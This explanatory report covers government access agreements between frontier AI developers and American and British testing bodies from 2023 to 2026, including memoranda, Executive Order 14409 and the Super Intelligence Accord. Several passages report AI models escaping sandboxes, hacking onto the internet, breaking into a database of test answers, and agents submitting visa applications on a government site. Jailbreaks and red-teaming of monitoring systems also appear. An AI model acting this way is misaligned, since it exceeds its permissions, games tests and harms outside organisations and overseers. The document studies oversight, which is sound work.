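# Government access agreements with frontier AI developers

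## What a government access agreement is

A government access agreement is a document in which a frontier AI developer and a government body settle in advance what government testers may examine at the company, when, and what they must keep confidential. Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Two small government testing bodies, one American and one British, do much of the examining. Most of these agreements are voluntary.

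### The two testing bodies

The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because of an executive order from late September. President Trump directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, TechRadar reported in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. CNA was using the new name by 12 October, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

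The center's tasks have changed much less than its name. The task list in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) reappears almost word for word, with "SI" for "AI", on NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Both lists include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.

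Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, shifted the institute's focus towards weapons, cyber-attacks and crime and away from bias and freedom of speech, though Kyle also said its work "won't change".

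Neither body is a regulator. Transformer, in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, pointed out that UK AISI lacks direct regulatory powers and that nobody at the American companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. The Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, put the American budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British one. Transformer put British funding at almost six times the American level and British staff at more than three times. The funding ratios differ, but by either one the United States, home to most frontier developers, has a much smaller testing body than Britain.

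### The pledges of 2023

Government access began with a speech on 12 June 2023, *PM London Tech Week speech*, in which the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. On 21 July seven companies made a set of voluntary commitments to the White House; Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, list them as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The text, which OpenAI reprinted in *Moving AI governance forward*, covers red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find its faults), information sharing with governments and the protection of unreleased models from theft. Neither this text nor the September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), includes a promise to let government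 testers examine a model. Accounts of what the companies agreed to at the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, varied in strength. In the statement from the testing session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments and companies recognised the importance of collaborating on tests, which "should be conducted before and after" deployment, but the statement contains no terms of access. The chair's summary of the summit, also from the UK government, described an agreement on "state-led testing" before release. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called it a "landmark agreement" and thanked the companies for deepening the "privileged access" that Britain already had. Axios, in *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023), noted that it was not clear which models would be tested, or when.

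### Why settle access before anyone needs it

A company may have a model for months before releasing it to the public. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites this precedent alongside researchers' expectations for later systems. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release.

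Twenty people is a small sample, but events in 2026 have matched what half of them expected. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that in July OpenAI pulled back a model over safety concerns, including that it had hacked its way onto the internet and posted benchmark results it had been told to keep private. The same model had made headlines in May for its mathematics, but the public had never had access to it. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that staff at both companies were alarmed about unreleased models. If those employees are right, some models may never be released, and tests that wait for release would never be run on them.

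Governments have little chance of finding models used only inside a company by themselves. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a released product constantly produces evidence, because users complain about it and researchers, journalists and competitors examine it. An internal model produces none of this evidence. Officials learn what the company chooses to tell them, and they can hardly ask to see a model they don't know exists.

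Access also takes time to prepare. Testers who will handle classified material need security clearances, somebody has to find and equip a secure site, lawyers on both sides have to agree who may see the results, and the company's engineers have to build the means of access. Britain's experience gives a rough idea of how long this takes. Sunak announced the promise of access in June 2023. The institute opened that November, and its first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready for the next year's models. In June 2024, a year after the promise, Anthropic disclosed that the institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch, as FedScoop recounts in *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Part of that year went into creating the institute, so the same job would presumably go faster today, but it still could not be done within the week that something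 goes wrong.

### The terms

If a company backs out of an access agreement, the consequences depend on the kind of obligation it is under. A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of intended cooperation that courts usually cannot enforce. The US AI Safety Institute signed one with OpenAI and another with Anthropic in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for access to major new models before and after release. The announcement does not include the text of the memoranda, so readers cannot tell from it whether any clause binds either party.

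A contract is a set of promises that a court will enforce. Under a nondisclosure agreement, for example, a company can sue a tester who leaks what it showed him. A statutory duty, by contrast, binds a company whether or not it agreed. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This duty to report requires much less of developers than a duty to provide access would. Kwon and Casper observe that the state does not receive the underlying evaluation data and that the law contains no mechanism for independent verification.

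The other terms describe what testers look at. Pre-deployment testing means that outsiders examine a model before the company releases it, as the British institute did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The version customers will get is often the wrong one to test, because its refusals can hide what it knows. If a model declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester learns something about its training to refuse but very little about its knowledge. A safeguards-off model has its refusals or filters reduced or removed so that testers can measure what it can do. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports that developers "frequently" supply such versions. Companies also keep "helpful-only" models, built to comply with any request, for their own research.

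Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing requests. Developers keep the weights of most frontier models secret. In the 2023 commitments, the companies agreed to treat weights as core intellectual property and to limit access to staff whose jobs require it. Some developers publish their weights, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI later assessed that model. Anyone can download a model whose weights are published, so a government needs an access agreement only to test models whose weights stay inside the company.

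Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any release. For example, Anthropic has said that its staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of the model's development (quoted in Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). Definitions vary. Kwon and Casper count only systems available exclusively within the developing organisation, while Charnock and colleagues count any model that does privileged work there, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. The broader definition seems more useful for access agreements, since a model can still shape its successors after it is released.

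A compute log records which jobs ran on which chips, for how long and at what load. If an entry showed ten thousand chips working on a single job for six weeks at nearly full load, an inspector would suspect a large training run, whatever the company had announced. Among the disclosures that Charnock and colleagues propose, the closest to a compute log is the monthly average share of a company's internal model use, measured in GPU-hours or a similar unit, that goes to models doing privileged work. One could calculate this figure from a log, but it reveals far less. Charnock and colleagues accept that even summary figures can be commercially sensitive, because a competitor might learn of a new training run well before release. They suggest giving the most sensitive figures only to regulators or to third parties under nondisclosure agreements.

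### Testing, continuing sight and emergency access

"Access" can mean routine testing before release, ongoing visibility into what happens inside the company, or entry in an emergency. A government can have any one of these without the others.

In routine testing, a company gives government testers limited time with a model that is nearly ready for sale, hears their findings and then releases the model. The company controls the timing, because testing follows its launch schedule. Testers can learn a lot about what a malicious customer could do with the model, but much less about what the model has been doing at the company in the preceding months. Testing is not always tied to a release, since NIST said that the more than 40 evaluations CAISI had completed by May 2026 included "state-of-the-art models that remain unreleased". But the companies offered those models for testing, or at least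 agreed to it.

Continuing sight means a regular flow of information about the models a company uses internally, whether or not a release is coming. It would cover roughly what Charnock and colleagues describe: which tasks the models do, how long they run without human steering, what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, which employees have access, and how the company has tried to break its own safeguards. One argument for it is that staff keep retraining internal systems and connecting them to other systems, so there is no fixed version to test, and a finding from March may not describe the system in June. Kwon and Casper compare this with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data. AI has no oversight close to that. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal deployment "appears absent",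 and the state laws passed since then have added periodic summaries. The deepest look that Charnock and colleagues describe came from a private organisation and depended on Anthropic's permission. David Rein of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

Emergency access lets officials examine a model in the days after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, Transformer reported that OpenAI had disclosed an escape from an isolated environment by guardrail-free versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model during a test of hacking skill. The models then broke into a database containing the test answers at Hugging Face, an unrelated company that hosts AI models and data. Officials investigating such an event would want, within days, the exact models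 involved, without guardrails, along with a full record of what they did and a list of everywhere else they were running. A test done before an earlier product launch would not provide this, and a quarterly summary would arrive too late. Incident-reporting rules are faster (72 hours under New York's RAISE Act, 15 days under SB 53), but they require only a report from the company and give officials no right to examine the model. This gap has led to proposals for a standby agreement, whose terms for deeper access take effect only when a specified event occurs.

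Axios's complaint about Bletchley, that nobody could tell which models or when, is one that a written agreement ought to be able to cure. Whether the existing ones do so comes down to four questions:

1. Depth: do testers get a chat window, a safeguards-off model, the weights, or the company's internal records?
2. Legal basis: if a developer refuses, can any government make it comply?
3. Secrecy: can a company show officials its most valuable secrets without losing them, and how much of what the officials find may the public learn?
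4. Durability under pressure: does voluntary access survive a crisis, when cooperation may cost the company a launch and the government may be angry with it?

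## The United States agreements from 2024 to 2026

The American arrangements are hard to assess against those four questions because the government has published little of what it agreed. By the end of 2026 it had testing agreements with five developers, an executive order on frontier models, a framework implementing part of the order, and a one-page accord with six companies. The order and the accord are public. One would expect to find the terms of access in the agreements and the framework, but no text of either is known to be public.

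### The memoranda of August 2024

The US AI Safety Institute announced memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. NIST said they provided for early access to "major new models" and joint research on how to measure capabilities and risks and how to reduce the risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. According to FedScoop, UK AISI had already shared its results on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the American institute in June, before the institute had an agreement with Anthropic.

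FedScoop thought the memoranda went further than the voluntary commitments that 16 companies had made to the Biden administration, since officials would now review the models themselves. How much further depends on wording that only the parties know. NIST wrote of access before public release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed "pre-release testing of our future models" in a post quoted in SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, told FedScoop that the institute would test models "before widespread deployment", which could allow testing after a few hundred customers had started using a model. They may all have meant the same thing, and press statements are a poor guide to a legal text. Without that text, outsiders cannot tell how many days the testers get, who decides that a model is "major", whether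 a company may hold one back, or how either side can end the arrangement.

The memoranda came during a fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Altman said it was important for testing to happen "at the national level", which TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* interpreted as a dig at the bill. TechRepublic also noted that the bill, unlike the memoranda, carried penalties. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said he hoped the work with the institute would offer a framework for "the rest of the world" to build on, according to Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds*.

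The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include all the frontier companies. By the time the briefing appeared, CAISI had largely closed the gap in company coverage, but the gap in public transparency had widened.

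### The agreements of May 2026

When Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, he also directed it to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons, MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reported. He wanted the center to assess foreign AI systems, look for backdoors in adversaries' systems, and argue abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation of American technology.

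On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said the center had also renegotiated its older partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, the administration's policy programme of July 2025. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", so those two are still memoranda of understanding. It is unclear whether the three new ones are too, because NIST calls them only "agreements". Neither NIST nor the companies have said which clauses changed in the renegotiation. The new versions might say less about safety research and more about weapons and hacking, but the press release is not enough to establish that.

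NIST gave more detail about how the testing works. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which matters because some of the most important questions are themselves secret. For example, an official who wants to know whether a model can fill in a missing step in a weapon design cannot type that step into a model running on a company's ordinary servers. Under Lutnick's directives, however, CAISI leads *unclassified* evaluations. Perhaps other agencies lead the classified ones and CAISI arranges their access, but NIST did not explain how the work is divided.

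Most press accounts of the announcement cited its figure of "more than 40" completed evaluations. The figure is less informative than it looks because NIST gave no breakdown, and the sentence before it covers assessments after release and "other research" as well as tests before release. The total may also include work such as CAISI's published evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had only just signed, so the unreleased American models evaluated presumably came mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic. The statement that developers "frequently" hand over models with safeguards off describes what companies tend to do, but does not establish whether any agreement requires it.

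Of the three new partners, Microsoft described its agreement in the most detail. It said it would work with government scientists to test its systems "in ways that probe unexpected behaviours" and to develop shared datasets and testing workflows, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Microsoft also said it had signed a similar agreement with UK AISI. Google declined to comment to Reuters, and xAI did not immediately respond.

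CAISI went from two partners in 2024 to five in 2026, including the developers of most of the leading American models. Meta appears in neither year's announcement. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier lab now took part in voluntary testing before release, which is true only if Meta is left out. CAISI added these partners without permanent legal standing, since Congress had not passed any of the draft bills that would have written it into law.

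Within weeks of the announcement, White House officials told CAISI to take it down while they finished an executive order on the same subject, according to sources in the Hindustan Times article *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Copies survive, including one on a press-release service. The article does not suggest that anyone cancelled the agreements, so the instruction seems to have been about who would speak for the government on AI testing.

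### From a 90-day draft to a 30-day order

The order grew out of alarm about Mythos, an Anthropic model that was exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. In April, Anthropic said that Mythos was too powerful for a public release and gave it to a handful of large technology and Wall Street companies. On 17 April, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and other officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and discussed Mythos among other subjects. The administration sped up its existing work on AI policy, according to Business Standard. Officials considered requiring government approval of new systems, and one draft of the order gave the government 90 days to review a model.

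The technology industry pushed back. David Sacks, Trump's former AI and crypto czar, took his objections to the president personally, according to several media reports cited by Business Standard. Trump was due to sign the order in late May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, telling reporters that he "didn’t like certain aspects" of it and feared that it would hurt the United States in its race with China. On 2 June, he signed a revised version that made participation clearly voluntary and limited the review period to 30 days. It is unclear from published accounts whether the version he refused to sign in May still had the 90-day review period, so the cancellation may not have led to the reduction.

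A month is probably enough to run existing tests, but probably too short to build a new one for an ability nobody expected or to have a second team check a surprising result. The Congressional Research Service raised a similar worry that the review might not last long enough for officials to identify potential risks.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, step by step

Section 3 of the order covers access (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). In it, Trump gave three bodies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a way to see models early: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence service; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, appears only among those the three must consult.

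Their first job was to build a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. The order is slightly unclear about whether the director also decides if individual models meet the threshold. The sentence on the director's determination directly follows the one on setting the threshold, but a later clause says "the Federal Government" determines whether a particular model meets it. Business Standard took the order to mean that the director makes both decisions, which is the more natural reading because the section gives no other official a decision of this kind.

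Because the process is classified, a developer cannot tell from public documents whether its model is covered. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The threshold also measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below it, and the government would have to rely on the CAISI agreements to access it.

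In the second step, under the voluntary framework, companies "would be able to" ask the government whether a model under development is covered. Section 3 contains no procedure for the government to call in a model that its developer has not offered. The Congressional Research Service saw a potential coverage gap because the system would not apply to the models of a major developer that declined to take part.

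If a model is covered, the developer can then give the government access to it, subject to rules on confidentiality and intellectual property. This access lasts up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Press accounts often get this wrong. Business Standard, for example, puts the 30 days before release "to the public", which can be months later. Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to banks and power companies on 1 November and to everyone else the following spring. Under the order, the government's access starts on 2 October at the earliest and ends when the banks get the model. On the press reading, it would start a few weeks before the spring launch, after the banks had used the model all winter. The drafters probably had such a release in mind, because Mythos had followed roughly this course, with chosen companies getting the model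 while the public waited.

The order's wording is therefore better for the government than the press version because officials see the model sooner. But it is also worse because developers keep changing models after their first partners get them, and nothing in section 3 covers a version retrained between November and the spring. The CAISI agreements might fill that gap, since NIST describes them as covering evaluation before models are publicly available.

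The phrase "up to" makes thirty days a maximum and sets no minimum, so a company that gave the NSA access for a few hours would comply with the text. Because the period counts back from a planned release, section 3 sets no period for a model that the company intends to keep for its own use. A developer could still ask whether such a model crosses the threshold.

In the last step, the developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who will get the model early. Anthropic had picked the first companies to receive Mythos, and on the day Trump signed the order it announced that 150 more organisations would get it. A developer that joins the framework gives officials a say in such choices. This may be a bigger concession than the testing for a company that wants to sell to some customers before others.

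The final provision of section 3 states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 as authority for a compulsory scheme, but the provision does not stop Congress from creating one or settle whether officials could rely on other laws. The order also gives nobody a right to sue the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to seek a remedy under a nondisclosure agreement or another law.

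Trump's order provided no new money, so the agencies have to carry it out with what Congress has already appropriated. The Congressional Research Service thought it unclear what resources the benchmarking would have, or who should do which part of it. It also pointed out that if the process works, sensitive details of the most capable models and the threats they pose will accumulate in federal computer systems, which would make those systems attractive to hackers.

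### The August framework and the submission of Astra

The agencies finished the voluntary framework on time or nearly on time. At the start of August, a White House official confirmed that it was final and that the administration would discuss it with industry that Tuesday, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still secret six weeks later. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. The White House did not answer the network's repeated requests for comment.

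There is a decent argument for keeping the test questions and thresholds secret. Developers who knew the questions could train their models on them, and foreign intelligence services could learn from a published threshold what the NSA considers dangerous. The argument for keeping the procedure secret is much weaker, because knowing how long officials keep a model, which agencies see it and what a company promises when it joins would not help anyone carry out an attack. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. Tim Harper, who works at the center, said that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law on these issues.

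Only one submission became public, because the company mentioned it. In early September, Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its new model, Astra, for review, and he called the process "productive". He did not say whether the NSA had found Astra to be a covered frontier model, how long officials had it, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. He told Axios that engaging closely with "the safety institutes in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere" would become more important as models grew more capable. That suggests CAISI still had a part in the testing, though the order had put the NSA in charge of the benchmark. A single favourable remark from the head of the company under review is weak evidence that the system works, but it does show that at least one leading developer used it for a flagship model, which sceptics of voluntary testing could not have taken for granted in June.

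### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration's next step had little to do with government testing. On 29 September, after a White House meeting, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, as xAI had by then become. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) sets out its four layers of controls:

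1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that keep models from hacking or otherwise getting into systems they should not reach.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes them if they don't.
3. An independent external auditor who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the team and the auditor and receives their reports.

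All four layers belong to the company or work for it, and none is a government tester. The law firm Crowell & Moring saw a change of direction, because Trump had ordered a system of government scrutiny of models in June and then endorsed what he called self-policing in September. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that he also called the standards "morally binding". The Accord is voluntary. On legislation, its text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. Crowell & Moring also warned that the regular meetings the signatories are promised to hold to set standards might raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs had already brought antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to "pace" development.

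The Accord also covers a different set of companies from the testing agreements. Meta and Nvidia signed it but have no announced agreement with the testing center, while Microsoft has an agreement but did not sign the Accord. The Accord does not commit Meta to letting the government test its models before release.

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it alongside Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles. At its first meeting, on 15 October, the Force set itself a term of 120 days, until mid-February 2027, and created three committees, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael leads the committee on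 reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement. Sacks, whose objections had helped delay the June order, was given the study of risks.

Michael's committee matters most for access. Its work includes developing ways for companies to give the government early warnings and "systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton cited an incident involving Anthropic as a reason the Force was considering compulsory incident reporting. During testing between May and August, Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Clayton said that officials "immediately told Anthropic" to help those affected patch their systems and to stop it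 from happening again. Compulsory reporting would be a real change in federal policy but, like the state reporting rules, would not by itself let officials examine a model.

In the most recent step, members of the Force and the six companies met on Thursday 3 December, the date given in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, and set deadlines for the Accord. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to the White House statement summarised in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Officials and companies also discussed recent discoveries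 by AI companies that bear on cryptography, and the White House repeated its view that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". This suggests that the companies bring sensitive findings to the government, but none of the deadlines in Reuters' summary concerns access for government testers.

The Accord is easier to check than it was in September because it now has dates. By early January, we should be able to see whether six companies have named auditors. The quality of the auditors will be harder to judge, because each company chooses its own and the Accord's published terms give the government no part in the audit.

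### The testing center in November 2026

CAISI, the center that holds the agreements, had meanwhile lost much of its standing. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the executive order, the Hindustan Times reported. Some in the administration were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national security memorandum from the same month named security officials in its section on AI threats but left CAISI out. The center kept testing models internally. By August, members of Congress were asking why its reports had stopped. Although the framework was finished by then, the center had not resumed publishing by 8 November, when the Associated Press described the state of the center, by then called CAISSI.

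The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has had trouble keeping a director. Tom's Hardware reports that Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity to take the job in April. He held it for only four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Other staff have left too, and the budget is still $10 million a year.

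Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked people at the center to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. But if the center cannot publish a finding and the office that receives it does not have to act on it, the finding can disappear without anyone outside noticing. This was already true in November, whichever side is right about the new reporting line.

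The work is also getting harder for an office of this size. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. But an agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way, and to find it the tester has to read every step the agent took. No standard method for doing this exists yet, even for simple tasks.

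OpenAI has been one of the center's main defenders. In June it argued to administration officials for preserving CAISI's power, and by August it had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. OpenAI may value the expertise of a civilian testing office, or it may prefer that office to the NSA. Analysts told the Hindustan Times that developers could worry about security officials deeming a model risky and slowing its release. CAISI has come to rely on OpenAI's help in Washington while examining the company's models, which is an uncomfortable position for a tester, especially one that cannot publish its findings.

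## British testing arrangements and their dependence on Washington

Britain's AI Security Institute has more money and staff than its American counterpart, and it still publishes its results, but it lacks a reliable supply of models to test. No British statute obliges developers to provide them, most frontier developers are American, and the institute relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September 2026 that goodwill was not enough, because the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models first.

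### The dispute over early access in 2024

In June 2023 three companies promised Sunak access to their models, without specifying which models or when. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that the companies were asking how long the tests would take and what would happen if the testers found a risk. In April Politico reported that Google DeepMind had allowed some testing before release, but that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not done so for their latest models. Jack Clark of Anthropic replied that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, objected to companies going through a separate procedure in every country.

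Both replies had some merit. Developers often change a model until shortly before launch, so a tester who wants the final version has very little time to test it, and a dozen governments asking for the same few days would be a real burden. But the companies could have foreseen these difficulties in 2023, when they accepted public credit for the promise.

Anthropic had agreed to testing by June 2024, and the British institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch that month. Google DeepMind says it has worked with the institute on testing its most capable models since November 2023 (Isaac and Larter, 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*). TechRepublic's *UK Deepens Ties With OpenAI to Compete With US & China* reported that OpenAI was also sharing frontier models with the institute by July 2025.

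### The joint tests of late 2024

The British and American institutes tested two models together that autumn. In November they published a report on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published one on o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Each company gave the institutes access to its model for a limited period before release.

The testers gave both models tasks in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They ran older models on the same tasks to see whether each new model was more capable than what people could already use. They also attacked Sonnet's safeguards and found that publicly available jailbreaks usually got past them. o1 performed about as well as the best earlier models on most tasks, and better on some hacking problems involving cryptography.

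The institutes called their findings preliminary and wrote that more time and resources could have changed them. This caveat matters most when a model does badly, because a low score after a short test may only mean that the testers hadn't yet found the right tools or instructions for the model. A high score is less open to this doubt because it proves that the model can do the task.

The work went deeper in 2025. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, the British institute described in September a partnership with its American counterpart on model security, in which developers gave testers deep access to their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI published their own accounts in October. The institute said the work was meant to inform governments about the risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. This help with security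 probably explains much of the companies' goodwill, since skilled attackers find faults in their products before criminals do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

### What the published memoranda contain

The British government published memoranda of understanding with three developers in 2025. Only one contains a promise of access to models. Most of their text concerns other subjects, such as better public services, scientific research and data centres.

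Peter Kyle and Dario Amodei signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February, the day before Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In it, the UK government and Anthropic agree to "continue their research collaboration" through Anthropic's partnership with the institute, to understand what AI systems can do and what security risks they bring. The memorandum has no clause on access to models.

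The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July and is looser still. Under it, the two sides will work together to understand capabilities and risks, which "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with the institute. The main addition is "a new technical information sharing programme". Such information is useful to testers but does not replace access to the model, and this memorandum has no access clause either.

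In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (December 2025), the company agrees to give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum runs for 36 months, until about the end of 2028. It doesn't define "priority", which could mean before the public, before other governments or only ahead of ordinary customers. It also doesn't define "technical access", which could mean anything from an ordinary connection to the model to much deeper inspection. No clause mentions testing before release, so Google DeepMind could argue that it had kept its word if it gave the institute a good connection to each new model on launch day.

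All three documents are voluntary, "not legally binding", and leave any binding agreements between the parties untouched. This suggests that the working terms may be elsewhere, perhaps in nondisclosure agreements. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, has written of "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers", in a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. No text of those arrangements is known to be public. Anthropic and OpenAI had both given the institute models before they signed the memoranda, so they may have made commitments on access outside them.

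### The tests of 2026

According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the institute tested the first Mythos model at its launch in April 2026 and OpenAI's flagship, Astra, shortly before its release in September. After Anthropic admitted that its agents had escaped from test environments and broken into outside organisations, the institute also published findings on what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. Its 2024 tests had mostly measured what models could do when asked, but by 2026 it was also studying what they did unprompted.

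On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test. The test simulates the computer network of an invented company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra finished without human help in 5 hours and 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*. The institute had spent five months building the test and had expected to use it for several more. De Zoete said the models completed it on their first attempt.

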